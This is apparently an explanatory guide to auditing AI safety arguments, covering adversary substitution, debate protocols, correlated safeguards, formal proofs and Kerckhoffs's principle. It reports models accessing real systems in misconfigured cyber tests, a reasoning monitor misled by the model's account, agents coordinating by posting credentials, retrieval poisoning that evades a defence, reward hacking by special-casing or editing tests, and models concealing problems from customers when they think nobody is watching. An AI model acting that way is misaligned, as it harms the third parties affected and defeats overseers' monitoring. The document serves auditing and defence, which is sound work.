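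Walsh did find hard cases in earlier work on the veto rule, under which each voter votes against one candidate. Manipulation was difficult when the votes were highly correlated and the election was finely balanced, but adding just one voter whose ballot was unrelated to the others made it easy again.

When a safety argument depends on a task being too hard, the auditor should ask in which cases it is too hard, by what method and with what resources. Cryptographers usually state what resources they assume the attacker has, and a developer who cannot do the same has probably shown only that the problem looks difficult.

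### No way out: four evaluations with an open connection

AI companies test their models' hacking ability with exercises on machines that are supposed to be cut off from the internet. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four such evaluations in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to other organizations. In all four, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misconfiguration in the test environment, which an outside partner had built. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), an earlier report on three of the cases, neither Anthropic nor the partner had known about the misconfiguration.

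In this case, "the machine has no internet access" was an assumption, although it sounds like an observation, because nobody had adequately checked it. The July report said that carefully validating every internet path before the evaluations began would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

The safety of the tests also depended on this assumption. Anthropic had run the models without the safeguards that accompany its public products because it wanted to measure everything they could do and believed the environment would contain them. The July report acknowledged that running the models this way is safe only if the environment does contain them.

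The false statement in the instructions also weakened another safeguard, the model's own judgement. A model that believes it is in a sealed simulation has less reason to avoid attacking a target. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to this mistaken belief. By September it had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and concluded that the models had also tended to disregard signs that the internet was real. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped unprompted once it realized that its target was real, but in most of the reruns it continued.

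"The network is closed" and "the model would not attack a real system" are therefore not independent protections. If the network is open but the developer has told the model that it is closed, the second protection becomes less reliable too.

#### Searching for the failures

Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents across six runs.

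The search used an AI agent, and the company was in a hurry to disclose what it found. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. In August, while collecting files for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found those transcripts and a fourth incident among them. That incident had happened in January, at least two months before any of the others.

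The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. This search found all four incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The second search is much better evidence than the first. It covered far more material and passed a basic check by finding the four cases Anthropic already knew about. That check was limited, however, because the cases were few and Anthropic designed the search after seeing them. The result also applies only to serious incidents. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes later disclosures of milder cases, in which Claude models used live websites in unintended ways. Anthropic responded by extending its cutoff of internet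 access to all internal evaluations.

An open connection is also much easier to find than its consequences. The first search found harm in six of 141,006 runs. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. A direct test of the network could have exposed the fault before the model started work, whether or not the model later used it.

Anthropic tested new monitors that examine a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. If a developer says that a monitor would have detected any escape, the auditor should ask whether the monitor checks network activity or relies on the model's account of it.

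### Proved: theorems and the systems around them

A proof can establish that no exploit of a certain kind exists, which no amount of testing can do. But the proof applies to a mathematical description of the system, and the people who wrote that description may have left out the part that an attacker uses.

Protected Wi-Fi networks use a procedure called the four-way handshake to agree on a new encryption key with each device. By 2017 the handshake was 14 years old, researchers had proved it secure, and nobody had found an attack on it apart from guessing the password. Vanhoef and Piessens, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, then showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using.

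Reinstalling the key reset a counter. The encryption depends on never using a counter value twice with the same key, so the reset removed the protection. The *Key Reinstallation Attacks* white paper explains that an attacker could then decrypt traffic and, with some types of encryption, forge it.

The proofs were correct. Vanhoef (2017) listed two of them in conference slides about the attack. One showed that the key stays secret, and the other that the encryption protocol is secure. The attacker did not need to learn the key, and the encryption is secure as long as the counter values never repeat. Neither proof covered the moment when the device installs the key, but people wrongly assumed that the two together covered the whole process.

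The handshake's fourteen years without an attack may have made matters worse, because they looked like independent support for the proof. A proof gives researchers a reason to look elsewhere, so the lack of attacks may partly reflect a lack of searching.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which keeps data consistent across several servers. The systems' developers had written proofs that the code was correct, and a computer had checked every step. The study still found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or give users wrong results.

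Eleven of the bugs were in the code that connects the verified program to the network, disk and operating system. Verdi's developers, for instance, assumed that a server would receive each request in one piece, and the server could crash when only part of a request arrived. Chapar's verified algorithm required a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A single lost message could permanently hide an update from some users.

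Three more bugs were in the verification tools, two of which could make a tool accept an incorrect program. The last two were in the specifications, which state what the developers want to prove. IronFleet's specification, for example, did not guarantee that the system would carry out each request exactly once. A proof that a program meets its specification is of little use to someone who needs a property the specification omits.

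The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, although they looked for them specifically in a study that took more than eight months. Mature systems without such proofs have many known bugs of that kind. This suggests that the proofs were effective for the parts they covered. However, the study looked at only three prototypes and concentrated on their source code and specifications, so it may have missed faults in other components that the proofs relied on.

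An auditor who finds a machine-checked proof in a safety case should therefore spend little time on its individual steps. The auditor should instead compare the theorem with the harm that the case is meant to rule out, and then test the assumptions where the verified part meets everything else. In the three systems, the parts that contained the bugs were typically a few hundred lines of code, out of totals between 20,000 and 54,000. Tests that Fonseca and colleagues built for those parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

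### Sorting the premises of the hidden-test argument

In the hidden-test argument, T4 (the red team found no way to cheat) is a "testing found none" premise, and T2 (the agent does not know how the grader works) is an "it does not know" premise.

T1 is the premise that code that passes the tests does what was asked, with rare exceptions. It is less obvious that this depends on a failed search, because it might only describe a sample of code. But the company also needs training not to find those exceptions, and would naturally argue that passing unseen tests without doing the task is too hard.

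Given the voting research, an auditor assessing that defence should ask the company to identify the tasks with few possible answers or few tests, because an average over all tasks would hide them. Even if cheating is hard on most tasks, the agent may practise cheating on the tasks where it is easy. For example, if a task calls for a yes-or-no answer and the grader checks three cases, a program that answers at random will pass one time in eight.

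T3 is the premise that the agent cannot reach the test files. Although "cannot" suggests a limit on the agent's abilities, T3 is mainly a "there is no way out" premise, because it depends on how the company has configured its machines. To see this, the auditor should ask what would make T3 false. Even a weak agent could open the files if somebody had left them readable. T3 would be an "it is not able" premise if only a more skilled agent could open them.

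Written out, T3 assumes at least the following:

- The company knows where every copy of the tests is, including backups, logs and old versions.
- Neither the agent nor any program that it can run has permission to read those copies.
- The grader's replies do not reveal what is in the files.
- These conditions hold on every machine throughout the 10 million training episodes, including after software updates and on machines that a contractor manages.

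An engineer may confirm all four for one machine and still be wrong about the others. Suppose the company spreads training evenly over 2,000 machines and one of them has the wrong permissions. The agent will be able to read the tests in 5,000 episodes, and a random check of 20 machines will miss the faulty one 99% of the time.

The company's configuration documents are weak evidence for T3, because they record what engineers intended. Better evidence would come from a program that tries to open the test files from the agent's own account on every machine, before training and after each update. But the program could try only the copies the company knows about, so the first assumption in the list would still depend on people having searched thoroughly for other copies.

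If T3 failed, T2 would probably also be false on the faulty machine. T4 could still be true, because the red team may have made all 2,000 attempts on a machine with the right permissions.

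## Replacing each trusted part with an adversary, one premise at a time

A café owner counts the cash in the till every evening. When it matches the printed record of sales, she concludes that nobody has taken any money. Now suppose she has a different cashier, who will do anything that keeps the two matching. This cashier sells a coffee, doesn't enter the sale and keeps the money. The cash still matches the record, so her conclusion does not follow from her premise.

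In an adversary substitution like this one, the auditor replaces one part of a system, in thought or in a test, with an opponent that does whatever the premise does not rule out. The owner doesn't have to suspect her real cashier to want to know how much of her confidence comes from the evening count and how much from her good opinion of the cashier.

The auditor picks a premise and names the trusted part of the system that it depends on, such as a model, a grader, a contractor or a network. The auditor then lists the information that part has and the actions it can take, including any unrelated to its job. A grader that scores code, for instance, may also write to a log that the agent can read. Next, the auditor replaces the part with an adversary that has all the same information and abilities, holds it to whatever the premise guarantees, and leaves the other premises unchanged. If the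 conclusion no longer follows, the argument depended on an unstated property of the real part.

### Weakening the opponent in steps

An opponent with no limits can break most arguments, so that result alone is not very informative. The auditor goes on to try weaker opponents:

- An unlimited opponent can carry out any computation and knows everything that the premises do not keep from it.
- A computationally limited opponent has a stated amount of computing power, time or attempts.
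- A realistic opponent has the knowledge and skill of the actual model, employee or attacker.
- Random error has no aim and does damage only by accident.

The auditor records the weakest opponent that still breaks the argument. In the café, a clumsy cashier who gives the wrong change causes a mismatch, and the owner notices it. But a cashier only needs to realize that unentered sales leave no trace to be able to steal without causing one. The owner's argument therefore holds for accidents but not for an ordinary dishonest employee.

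*Crash Omission Byzantine* (2021), a guide to results about unreliable computers, uses a rule that can save the auditor work. If a method withstands a strong opponent, it also withstands weaker ones, and if no method can withstand a weak opponent, none can withstand a stronger one. The rule holds only if each opponent can do everything that the weaker ones can. A real model that has read the grader's source code doesn't count as weaker than a computationally limited opponent that hasn't, so the auditor should give the stronger opponents that knowledge too.

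### Crashes and lies, accidents and choices

In some fields, mathematicians have worked out exactly what more a system needs if a part is hostile rather than just faulty. For example, a group of computers may have to agree on a single record, such as a bank balance. An engineer may assume that at most f of them will fail, but "fail" could mean that a machine stops or that it sends different false messages to different machines.

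*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) studies networks in which message delays have a limit, but the limit is unknown or may not hold from the start. It proves that agreement requires at least 2f + 1 machines if f of them may crash, and at least 3f + 1 if f of them may send false messages.

To see why, let n be the number of machines, of which up to f may crash. A machine cannot wait for all n to answer, so it has to decide after hearing from n − f. Another machine may decide after hearing from a different group of n − f. If the two groups had no member in common, the two machines could reach different decisions. Any two such groups share at least n − 2f members, so they are sure to overlap only if n is at least 2f + 1. If the f faulty machines are adversarial, however, one that belongs to both groups could send each deciding machine a different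 answer. All f might be among the shared members, so the groups must share at least f + 1 members to guarantee that one is not adversarial, which requires n to be at least 3f + 1.

A company with 21 machines can therefore tolerate ten crashes but only six machines that send false messages. These limits also depend on the network. Dwork and colleagues tabulated results showing that agreement is possible with any number of such machines if messages always arrive within a known time and nobody can forge a signature. If delays have no limit, no number of machines can guarantee agreement, even when only one may crash.

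The cost can be much higher when a message has to cross a noisy line. Suppose the line flips each bit with probability p, at random. The most information that a reliable code can carry per bit sent is

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For p = 0.3 this is about 0.12, so a sender needs eight or nine bits to convey one. That is slow but usable.

If an opponent chooses which 30% of the bits to flip, a block can carry at most four distinct messages, however long it is. With five possible messages and a block of 1,000 bits, the five encodings split at best two against three at each position, so at most six of the ten pairs differ there. This means two encodings differ in at most 600 places on average, so at least one pair differs in no more than 600. The opponent flips half of the places where that pair differs, at most 300, and the receiver can't tell which of the two messages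 the sender meant.

The opponent can also be very simple. Guruswami and Smith, in *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels* (2010), proved that once p exceeds 1/4, no code with a positive rate lets the receiver settle on a single message, even against an opponent that handles each bit as it passes and remembers nothing about earlier bits. Such an opponent can hold the encoding of some other message and, wherever the passing bit differs from it, toss a coin to decide whether to flip that bit. The received bits are then equally likely to have come from either message.

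An opponent is much less dangerous if it has to choose the flips without regard to the transmission. Guruswami and Smith constructed efficient codes that achieve the full rate of 0.12 against such an opponent. According to *Error Correction by Structural Simplicity* (2015), Lipton showed that a sender and receiver who share secret randomness can also reach that rate against an opponent with limited computing power. *Explicit Capacity-achieving Codes for Worst-Case Additive Errors* (2009) describes another option, in which the receiver accepts a short list of possible messages instead of one. For this system, the auditor should ask what the opponent can see before asking how much it can compute.

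### Parts that fail together

After testing each premise separately, the auditor gives one adversary control of several parts at once, because two safeguards that look independent may fail for the same reason. This matters because developers often layer safeguards, expecting one to catch what another misses.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each of two safeguards misses an attack, and ρ the correlation between their failures. The chance that both miss the same attack is

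p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their failures, that rises to 5.5%. The second safeguard still helps, but far less than the developer expected.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) distinguishes three measurements that developers may confuse. In the first, a tester attacks each of two safeguards separately and checks whether the same harmful requests eventually get past both. In the second, the tester gives both safeguards identical inputs and counts how often both fail, which is what the formula describes. In the third, the tester attacks the assembled system, which is what a real attacker would face. The first measurement puts no limit on the second, and neither predicts the third.

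They tried all three on seven safeguards around two small open-weight models from 2023. Some harmful requests are easier to get through than others whatever the safeguard, so they got a baseline for the first measurement by running the same attack repeatedly with no safeguard in place. The correlation between runs was 0.62, and no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded it. The experiment could not separate a weakness shared by two safeguards from some requests being easier, so it does not show that the safeguards fail independently.

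In the third measurement, estimates built from safeguards tested one at a time were too optimistic about the assembled system wherever the comparison was precise enough to be informative. They also put its refusal rate on harmless requests at 60%, when the measured rate was 83%. One safeguard provided most of the protection, but its strength depended on the attacker. It let through 3% of attempts by one type of automated attack and 19% of attempts by another that had a thirtieth of the search budget.

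Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the shared model is a possible common cause, because an input that makes it behave unusually may mislead several of the seven safeguards around it. An auditor can look for other common causes by asking which parts share training data, a supplier, an administrator's password or a design team.

### Debate, where the search has to succeed

If a question is too hard for people to check a model's answer, a model trained on their approval may learn to be convincing instead of correct. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a remedy. One model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person decides which model won.

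*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model has written a large change to a program. An opposing model claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first model defends the function step by step, and the dispute narrows to a call to a software library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and its opponent replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to check which version is installed.

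The safety argument for debate is that false answers lose. This assumes the honest debater will find the flaw in any wrong answer, so it requires a search to succeed, unlike most search-dependent premises, which require one to fail. In the original theory, the search succeeded because both debaters had unlimited computing power. The auditor should therefore substitute a dishonest debater and limit both sides to realistic resources.

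#### Obfuscated arguments

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported experiments with human debaters and judges in *Debate update* (2020). They found that a dishonest debater can often make what they called an obfuscated argument, which has a fatal error that neither side can locate.

They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. The honest debater uses a standard test that shows the number has prime factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false. But anyone who could reliably tell which one, as the debaters kept dividing the range, could factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest proof must have a mistake somewhere.

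Barnes and Christiano acknowledged that a judge might see through this example because factoring is famously hard. They were more troubled that they could construct such arguments for every ordinary physics question they had been studying. The dishonest debater repeatedly asserts smaller claims, each of which is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, ten of them will include at least one falsehood 99.9% of the time. The debater can then use the false claims to support the answer without knowing which ones they are.

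The judge can't rule against all long arguments that nobody can check fully, because some of them are honest. Every step the judge examines in an honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in an obfuscated one.

Even an opponent with no more computing power than the honest debater and no private knowledge of the flaw can therefore break the argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust only arguments that are small or robust enough for random checks to expose a flaw.

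#### A safety case that depends on debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) use the example of an AI agent that does research for an AI company inside a data center with no outside connection. To argue that the agent is safe, the developer must defend four claims: that training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, that an agent that plays well rarely gives wrong answers, that continued training keeps errors rare while the agent is in use, and that so few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

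To test the first claim, the auditor can substitute an agent that resists being changed by training. Such an agent could avoid strategies that the judge would reward, so that training never reinforces them. The sketch therefore requires evidence that the agent is not holding back, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to get robust evidence of this.

The second claim assumes that obfuscated arguments do not win, that small errors do not change the outcome, and that the judge's decisions are reliable. A hostile debater might exploit the judge by changing the meaning of a term between parts of the argument. A judge who sees only the last disputed point would not notice the change.

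The sketch also replaces the human judge with a model, and the evidence suggests this substitution matters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41% to 58%, while the weaker AI judges showed no such benefit. A developer who tests debate on people and then trains with a simulated judge needs a separate reason to think the simulation is good enough. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a more encouraging experiment on training with AI feedback, but it lists making judges harder to exploit as future work.

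For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues made their own adversary substitution by assuming that each remaining error does as much harm as a highly competent adversary could make it do. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in one run and 0.1% of them are errors, it will make about ten errors, so the claim holds only if serious sabotage takes well over ten bad actions. They therefore limited the argument to uses in which a few errors cannot do much damage. Even there, they judged that the argument was not strong with current techniques.

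#### Winning without finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so the honest side no longer has to locate the flaw. In their version, a prover called Alice splits her claim into smaller ones, and an estimator called Bob only states how likely each is to be true. Alice must then pick one of Bob's probabilities and bet that it is too high or too low. The debate continues from there until a person judges the final small claim.

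Suppose Alice divides a false claim into 100 smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that one is false and give each a 1% chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks is almost certainly true, so Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point and she gains almost nothing. Under the old rules, Bob would have lost because he could not find the flaw.

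The new rules make some honest arguments harder to win, because Bob can cast a little doubt on many small claims at once. The protocol therefore requires stable arguments. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. If two thirds of studies support a drug, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that most studies support it, so ρ is 4. If 50 studies out of 99 support the drug, one error is enough, so ρ is 50. A proof that needs all of its 1,000 steps has a ρ of 1,000.

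The protocol rejects unstable arguments whether or not they are true, so instability makes it less useful but not less safe. The protocol also assumes that an honest Alice can answer all the smaller questions herself, and its guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The bound on Bob's computing needs includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of smaller claims at each step. For ten claims, that factor is about a billion.

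The proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. Its method for constructing the strategy requires the true answers, so nobody could use it in practice. The proof doesn't show whether ordinary training would find such a strategy, so this is another search that has to succeed. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability, which three of the researchers later found and fixed.

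*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplified the rules. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too fragile, in which case she loses, or picks one of her smaller claims at random to dispute. If Alice falsely asserts that two thirds of the studies support the drug, she must be wrong about at least a quarter of the studies she counts as favourable, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false claim. The protocol works for each individual question, and Bob can follow the same instructions whatever Alice does.

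Bob must pick a false claim at every level of the debate, so with d levels his chance of catching her is at least 1 in ρᵈ. For five levels, that minimum is 1 in 1,024 when ρ is 4 and about 1 in 300 million when ρ is 50. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. This largely confirms the limit that Barnes and Christiano suspected. Debate can avoid depending on a clever search for the flaw only for arguments in which false conclusions require many flaws.

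All these guarantees concern the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) substitutes a debater that gives the judge the right verdict but also has a hidden aim. A debater can usually win in many ways, so it can choose which true points to make, and in what order, to influence what the judge believes about something else. In the paper's mathematical model, small biases in these choices did not affect who won, but the information they conveyed could build up over many rounds. A premise that debate produces correct verdicts would not rule out this influence.

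### Does worst-case reasoning reject every usable design?

In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano applies this kind of reasoning to whole approaches to AI safety. He proposes a training method, then looks for any plausible story in which it produces a model that deceives its developers and resists correction. If he finds one, he looks for a better method. He argues that inventing one story of failure is often easier than finding out how a method behaves in practice. A method that works in every plausible story also doesn't depend on guesses about what future neural networks will learn.

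Yudkowsky (2016), in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, goes further by asking whether an AI would still be safe if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome. He writes that if NASA engineers found a software bug that would blow up a rocket when four planets aligned, they would fix it even if no such alignment were due for a century. On this view, a system that searches for ways around its safeguards is already defective, even if its designers expect the search to find nothing.

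One objection is that every design fails under some conditions. Christiano reports that many people think his task is impossible. One commenter on his article observed that most possible bridge designs would fall down, yet anyone could make money betting that newly finished bridges will stand. Another replied that this bet works only because somebody knows how to design a bridge that stands, and nobody yet knows how to do the same for AI.

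Christiano's main reply is that only plausible failures count. For example, he rejected one of his own failure stories because it required a computer to simulate in physical detail a world that included the computer itself. He put the chance of finding a method he could not break at 25–50%, and thought that even failure would probably identify a specific hard case for others to study. Yudkowsky's test is also less demanding than it first appears, because an AI given unlimited power can pass by noticing that something strange has happened and shutting itself down, instead of using the power well. He accepts safeguards based on estimates of an AI's real abilities, but only as a second line of defence.

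These replies only partly answer the charge. "Plausible" is vague, and Christiano agreed with a commenter that it covers a range of standards. He also expected the best available evidence for a method to be good arguments and some years of failing to find a plausible way for it to go wrong. That evidence also includes a failed search, though by researchers instead of the model.

An audit can use worst-case reasoning without making it the standard for approval. Auditors can imagine an unlimited opponent to help find unstated premises. Whether to use the system should depend mainly on the weakest opponent that breaks the argument and on whether the system could plausibly face one that strong. The café owner can reasonably accept that a master forger would defeat her evening count, but not that any cashier could.

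### Auditing T1

T1 is the premise that code passing the hidden tests does what was asked, with rare exceptions. Suppose the company's evidence is that its engineers read a sample of passing programs before training and found 99% of them correct. The trusted part is whatever produced those programs, which was mostly trying to do the task. The auditor replaces it with a process that chooses programs only because they pass.

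One task from the billing software is to write a function that calculates the tax on an invoice, with 20 invoices as hidden tests. A program can pass by special-casing, which means handling the tested cases and ignoring the rest of the task.

| What chooses the program | A program that passes | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|
| An unlimited opponent | Stores the 20 expected answers and returns zero for any other invoice | No |
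| A search with 10 million scored attempts | Combines whatever shortcuts have scored well on similar tasks | No |
| The agent, with what it knows about software | Handles common invoices and ignores those with two tax rates | No, if the tests leave those out |
| Random error | Has an occasional slip that the tests miss | Yes, if the company accepts the error rate |

The agent can write the third program without breaking T2 or T3. It doesn't need to read the test files or know how this grader works, because it has seen a lot of published code and can guess what people usually test. The next step in the audit is to ask what the agent could do if it knew more. Li and colleagues note that models in slightly misconfigured training environments often cheat more crudely, by editing the tests so that they always pass. This would violate T3, so it belongs in a separate substitution.

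A calculation shows how training could make T1 false. Suppose that at first the agent special-cases one attempt in 200, that these attempts pass 90% of the time, and that honest attempts pass 50% of the time. About 99% of passing programs are then honest, as the engineers found. Suppose also that each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to how often it passes. The ratio of special-cased to honest attempts then grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, each round. After nine rounds, half of all attempts and nearly two thirds of passing programs are special-cased.

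In real training, honest attempts would probably improve too, and if they came to pass 90% of the time, special-casing would stop becoming more common. But the engineers cannot tell from their sample which approach will improve faster. The sample supports a narrower premise, that passing code usually does what was asked when nobody has selected it for passing.

The auditor should also test T1 together with T4, the red team's failure to find a way to cheat. Suppose the engineers who wrote the tests also briefed the red team. If they forgot about invoices with two tax rates, they probably left them out of both the tests and the briefing. The red team's clean report would look like independent support for the tests, even though the same oversight had weakened both. An agent that ignored those invoices would pass the tests, and nobody would have asked the red team to try that way of cheating.

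## Asking what would happen if the model knew the protocol

The parent's locked medicine cabinet is no less secure if a teenager reads the lock's manual, because knowing that the lock has five dials and one combination isn't enough to open it. If the teenager learns the combination, the parent can set a new one in a minute. But if the dials click at the right digits, anyone who knows about the clicks can open the lock, even after the parent changes the combination.

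In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs made this distinction a rule for military ciphers. He wrote that a cipher must not depend on secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy gets hold of it. Engineers now take Kerckhoffs's principle to mean that a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows its whole design, and that only a small, replaceable key should be secret. An army can rarely keep a design secret for long because too many people use it, and replacing a leaked design may take years.

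Many AI safety arguments depend on a model not knowing how its developer tests, grades or monitors it. The auditor therefore lists the facts the model must not know and asks how it could learn them. The auditor then separates secret keys from facts about the design, which make up most of the list, and reruns the argument for each fact, assuming the model knows it.

### Listing what the model must not know

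Some premises implicitly assume that the model does not know something. For example, "The monitor catches sabotage" may be true only while the model does not know which files the monitor skips. For each premise, the auditor asks what a model would have to know to make the premise false, and then how the model could learn it.

One way a model could learn the protocol is from its training data. Anthropic asked its models about 21 software bugs without showing them the code. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 recalled none of them. Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled 8 to 10 of the 10 bugs disclosed through 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed later. An auditor should assume that a capable model may know anything published before its training data ends, even if its predecessor did not.

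A model can also learn from its instructions, the files it opens and the error messages it receives. It can infer facts nobody wrote down, for instance by noticing that a task is suspiciously tidy. It can also learn from other copies of itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran several copies of Claude Mythos 5 on the same hacking exercise. One copy publicly posted its account credentials for other agents to find and later left written instructions on how to coordinate, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

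A fact counts as a key if the developer can replace it quickly and knowing the old version then becomes useless. Suppose employees read a random 5% of an agent's work each day. The day's selection is a key, because tomorrow's will be different. The 5% rule and what the employees look for are part of the design. A password that nobody changes should also be treated as part of the design.

The auditor reruns the argument assuming the model knows one design fact at a time, then assuming it knows all of them. For a key, the auditor asks what could happen after it leaks and before it is replaced.

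### A defence that failed once the attacker had read about it

Many AI systems look up documents before answering questions, so anyone who can add documents can plant a false answer. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, built a three-layer defence. One layer screens documents as they arrive, another ranks the retrieved documents by how trustworthy they appear, and the last compares answers from three companies' models. To test it, they planted five documents for each of 100 questions in a collection of 2.7 million passages. The attack succeeded 79% of the time without the defence and 1% with it.

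The screening layer was responsible for essentially all of this improvement, and it relied on one clue. Each planted document repeated the target question word for word, which gave it a suspicion score of exactly 0.5, the threshold for rejection. Mohanty and colleagues then acted as an attacker who had read the specification. They left out the question and gave each document an ordinary title, and all 500 documents passed the screening.

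The attack now succeeded 62% of the time against the defence and 56% of the time without it. The other layers did not compensate, partly because they used agreement as a sign of truth and the planted documents agreed with one another. In a separate trial where all five retrieved documents were false, the three models agreed almost perfectly and gave the attacker's answer 99% of the time.

Mohanty and colleagues concluded that the defence gave no measurable protection against an informed attacker. Comparing the same altered documents with and without the defence supports that conclusion, but an attacker who faced no defence would use the original documents, which succeed 79% of the time. The defence therefore still lowers an informed attacker's success rate by about 17 percentage points in this collection, and by four in another that they tested. An auditor who reveals a fact should record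 how much protection is left, since the developer may be able to defend a smaller claim. Even that claim may not hold, because this attacker made only two changes to the formatting, and attackers who adapted further have broken many other published defences.

### How to tell a model something

An auditor can recheck some arguments by reasoning alone, but an experiment is usually better because it is hard to predict how a model will use new knowledge. The easiest method is to state the relevant fact about the protocol in the prompt. This works well when the fact is true and the model has little reason to doubt it, such as a description of its grader. It works less well for a claim like "nobody is monitoring this conversation", because the model could reasonably suspect that a tester wrote it as a trap.

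In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) stated a false fact in the prompt of a model with 8 billion parameters. The model treated the fact as its own knowledge in only 9% of answers to simple questions. When it went along with the fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) told several models that they were in real use, but the models still judged the conversation to be a test 15% to 55% of the time.

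Synthetic document fine-tuning goes further by training the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, which the tester generates as if the fact were true. The model then tends to use the fact as background knowledge. Researchers who call this a "belief" usually mean only that the model behaves this way. The method needs a new training run for each set of facts, and Sutradhar and Roger found that it made their models worse at telling real things from invented ones.

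They tried to avoid the repeated runs by training one model on documents about thousands of false facts, each stated in a marked place in the prompt. A tester could then put any new fact in that place. The share of answers that treated a new fact as known rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. However, the model abandoned a fact more easily when challenged than a model trained on that fact alone.

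Sutradhar and Roger raised these rates again with further training that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt. But this reward was almost the same as their measure of belief, so the model may partly have learned just to avoid mentioning the prompt. They acknowledged this, and found no sign in the model's internal activity that it registered the facts as false. Their first attempts to use the method in alignment audits gave negative results, because the small models often already behaved as if they believed ordinary prompts.

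### Measuring what a model does when it thinks nobody is watching

A model with a hidden goal might behave well only because it suspects someone is watching. If so, its good behaviour in tests is evidence of safety only while the suspicion lasts. *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic document fine-tuning to measure how much of this good behaviour depends on that suspicion.

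Haroen and colleagues ran most of their tests in two versions. In the monitored version, the model had good reason to think its developers would read its output. The unmonitored version added a cue that monitoring was off, such as a notice from an IT department. They called the difference in the rate of bad behaviour between the two versions the oversight gap. They then trained the model on invented documents that made the cue credible, and measured the gap again. If it widened, the risk of detection had probably been suppressing bad behaviour. Comparing the gaps should cancel out any general change the training caused.

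The researchers first looked for a model that behaved like this naturally, but none of the 13 they tried did so reliably. Most either refused to misbehave, citing honesty, or misbehaved while acknowledging the test. So the researchers built their own examples. They instructed Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.1 to pursue a hidden goal only when confident that nobody would know. They also wanted a model whose tendency did not come from an instruction, so they used a version of GPT OSS 120B that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to seek reward.

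In the simplest test, Kimi was a sales assistant for a fitness subscription. Customers must cancel at least 14 days before they are charged, but the company sends its renewal notice only seven days before, when it is too late to cancel. A customer asks if there is anything to know before paying, and an honest assistant would explain this. Before the training, Kimi often dismissed the IT notice as a trick and usually told the customer about the problem. Afterwards, it usually accepted the IT notice and concealed the problem.

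| Test | With the cue, before and after training | Without the cue, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty with a customer (Kimi) | 11% → 90% | 3% → 14% |
| Cheating on ImpossibleBench coding tasks (DeepSeek) | 16% → 58% | 0% → 0% |
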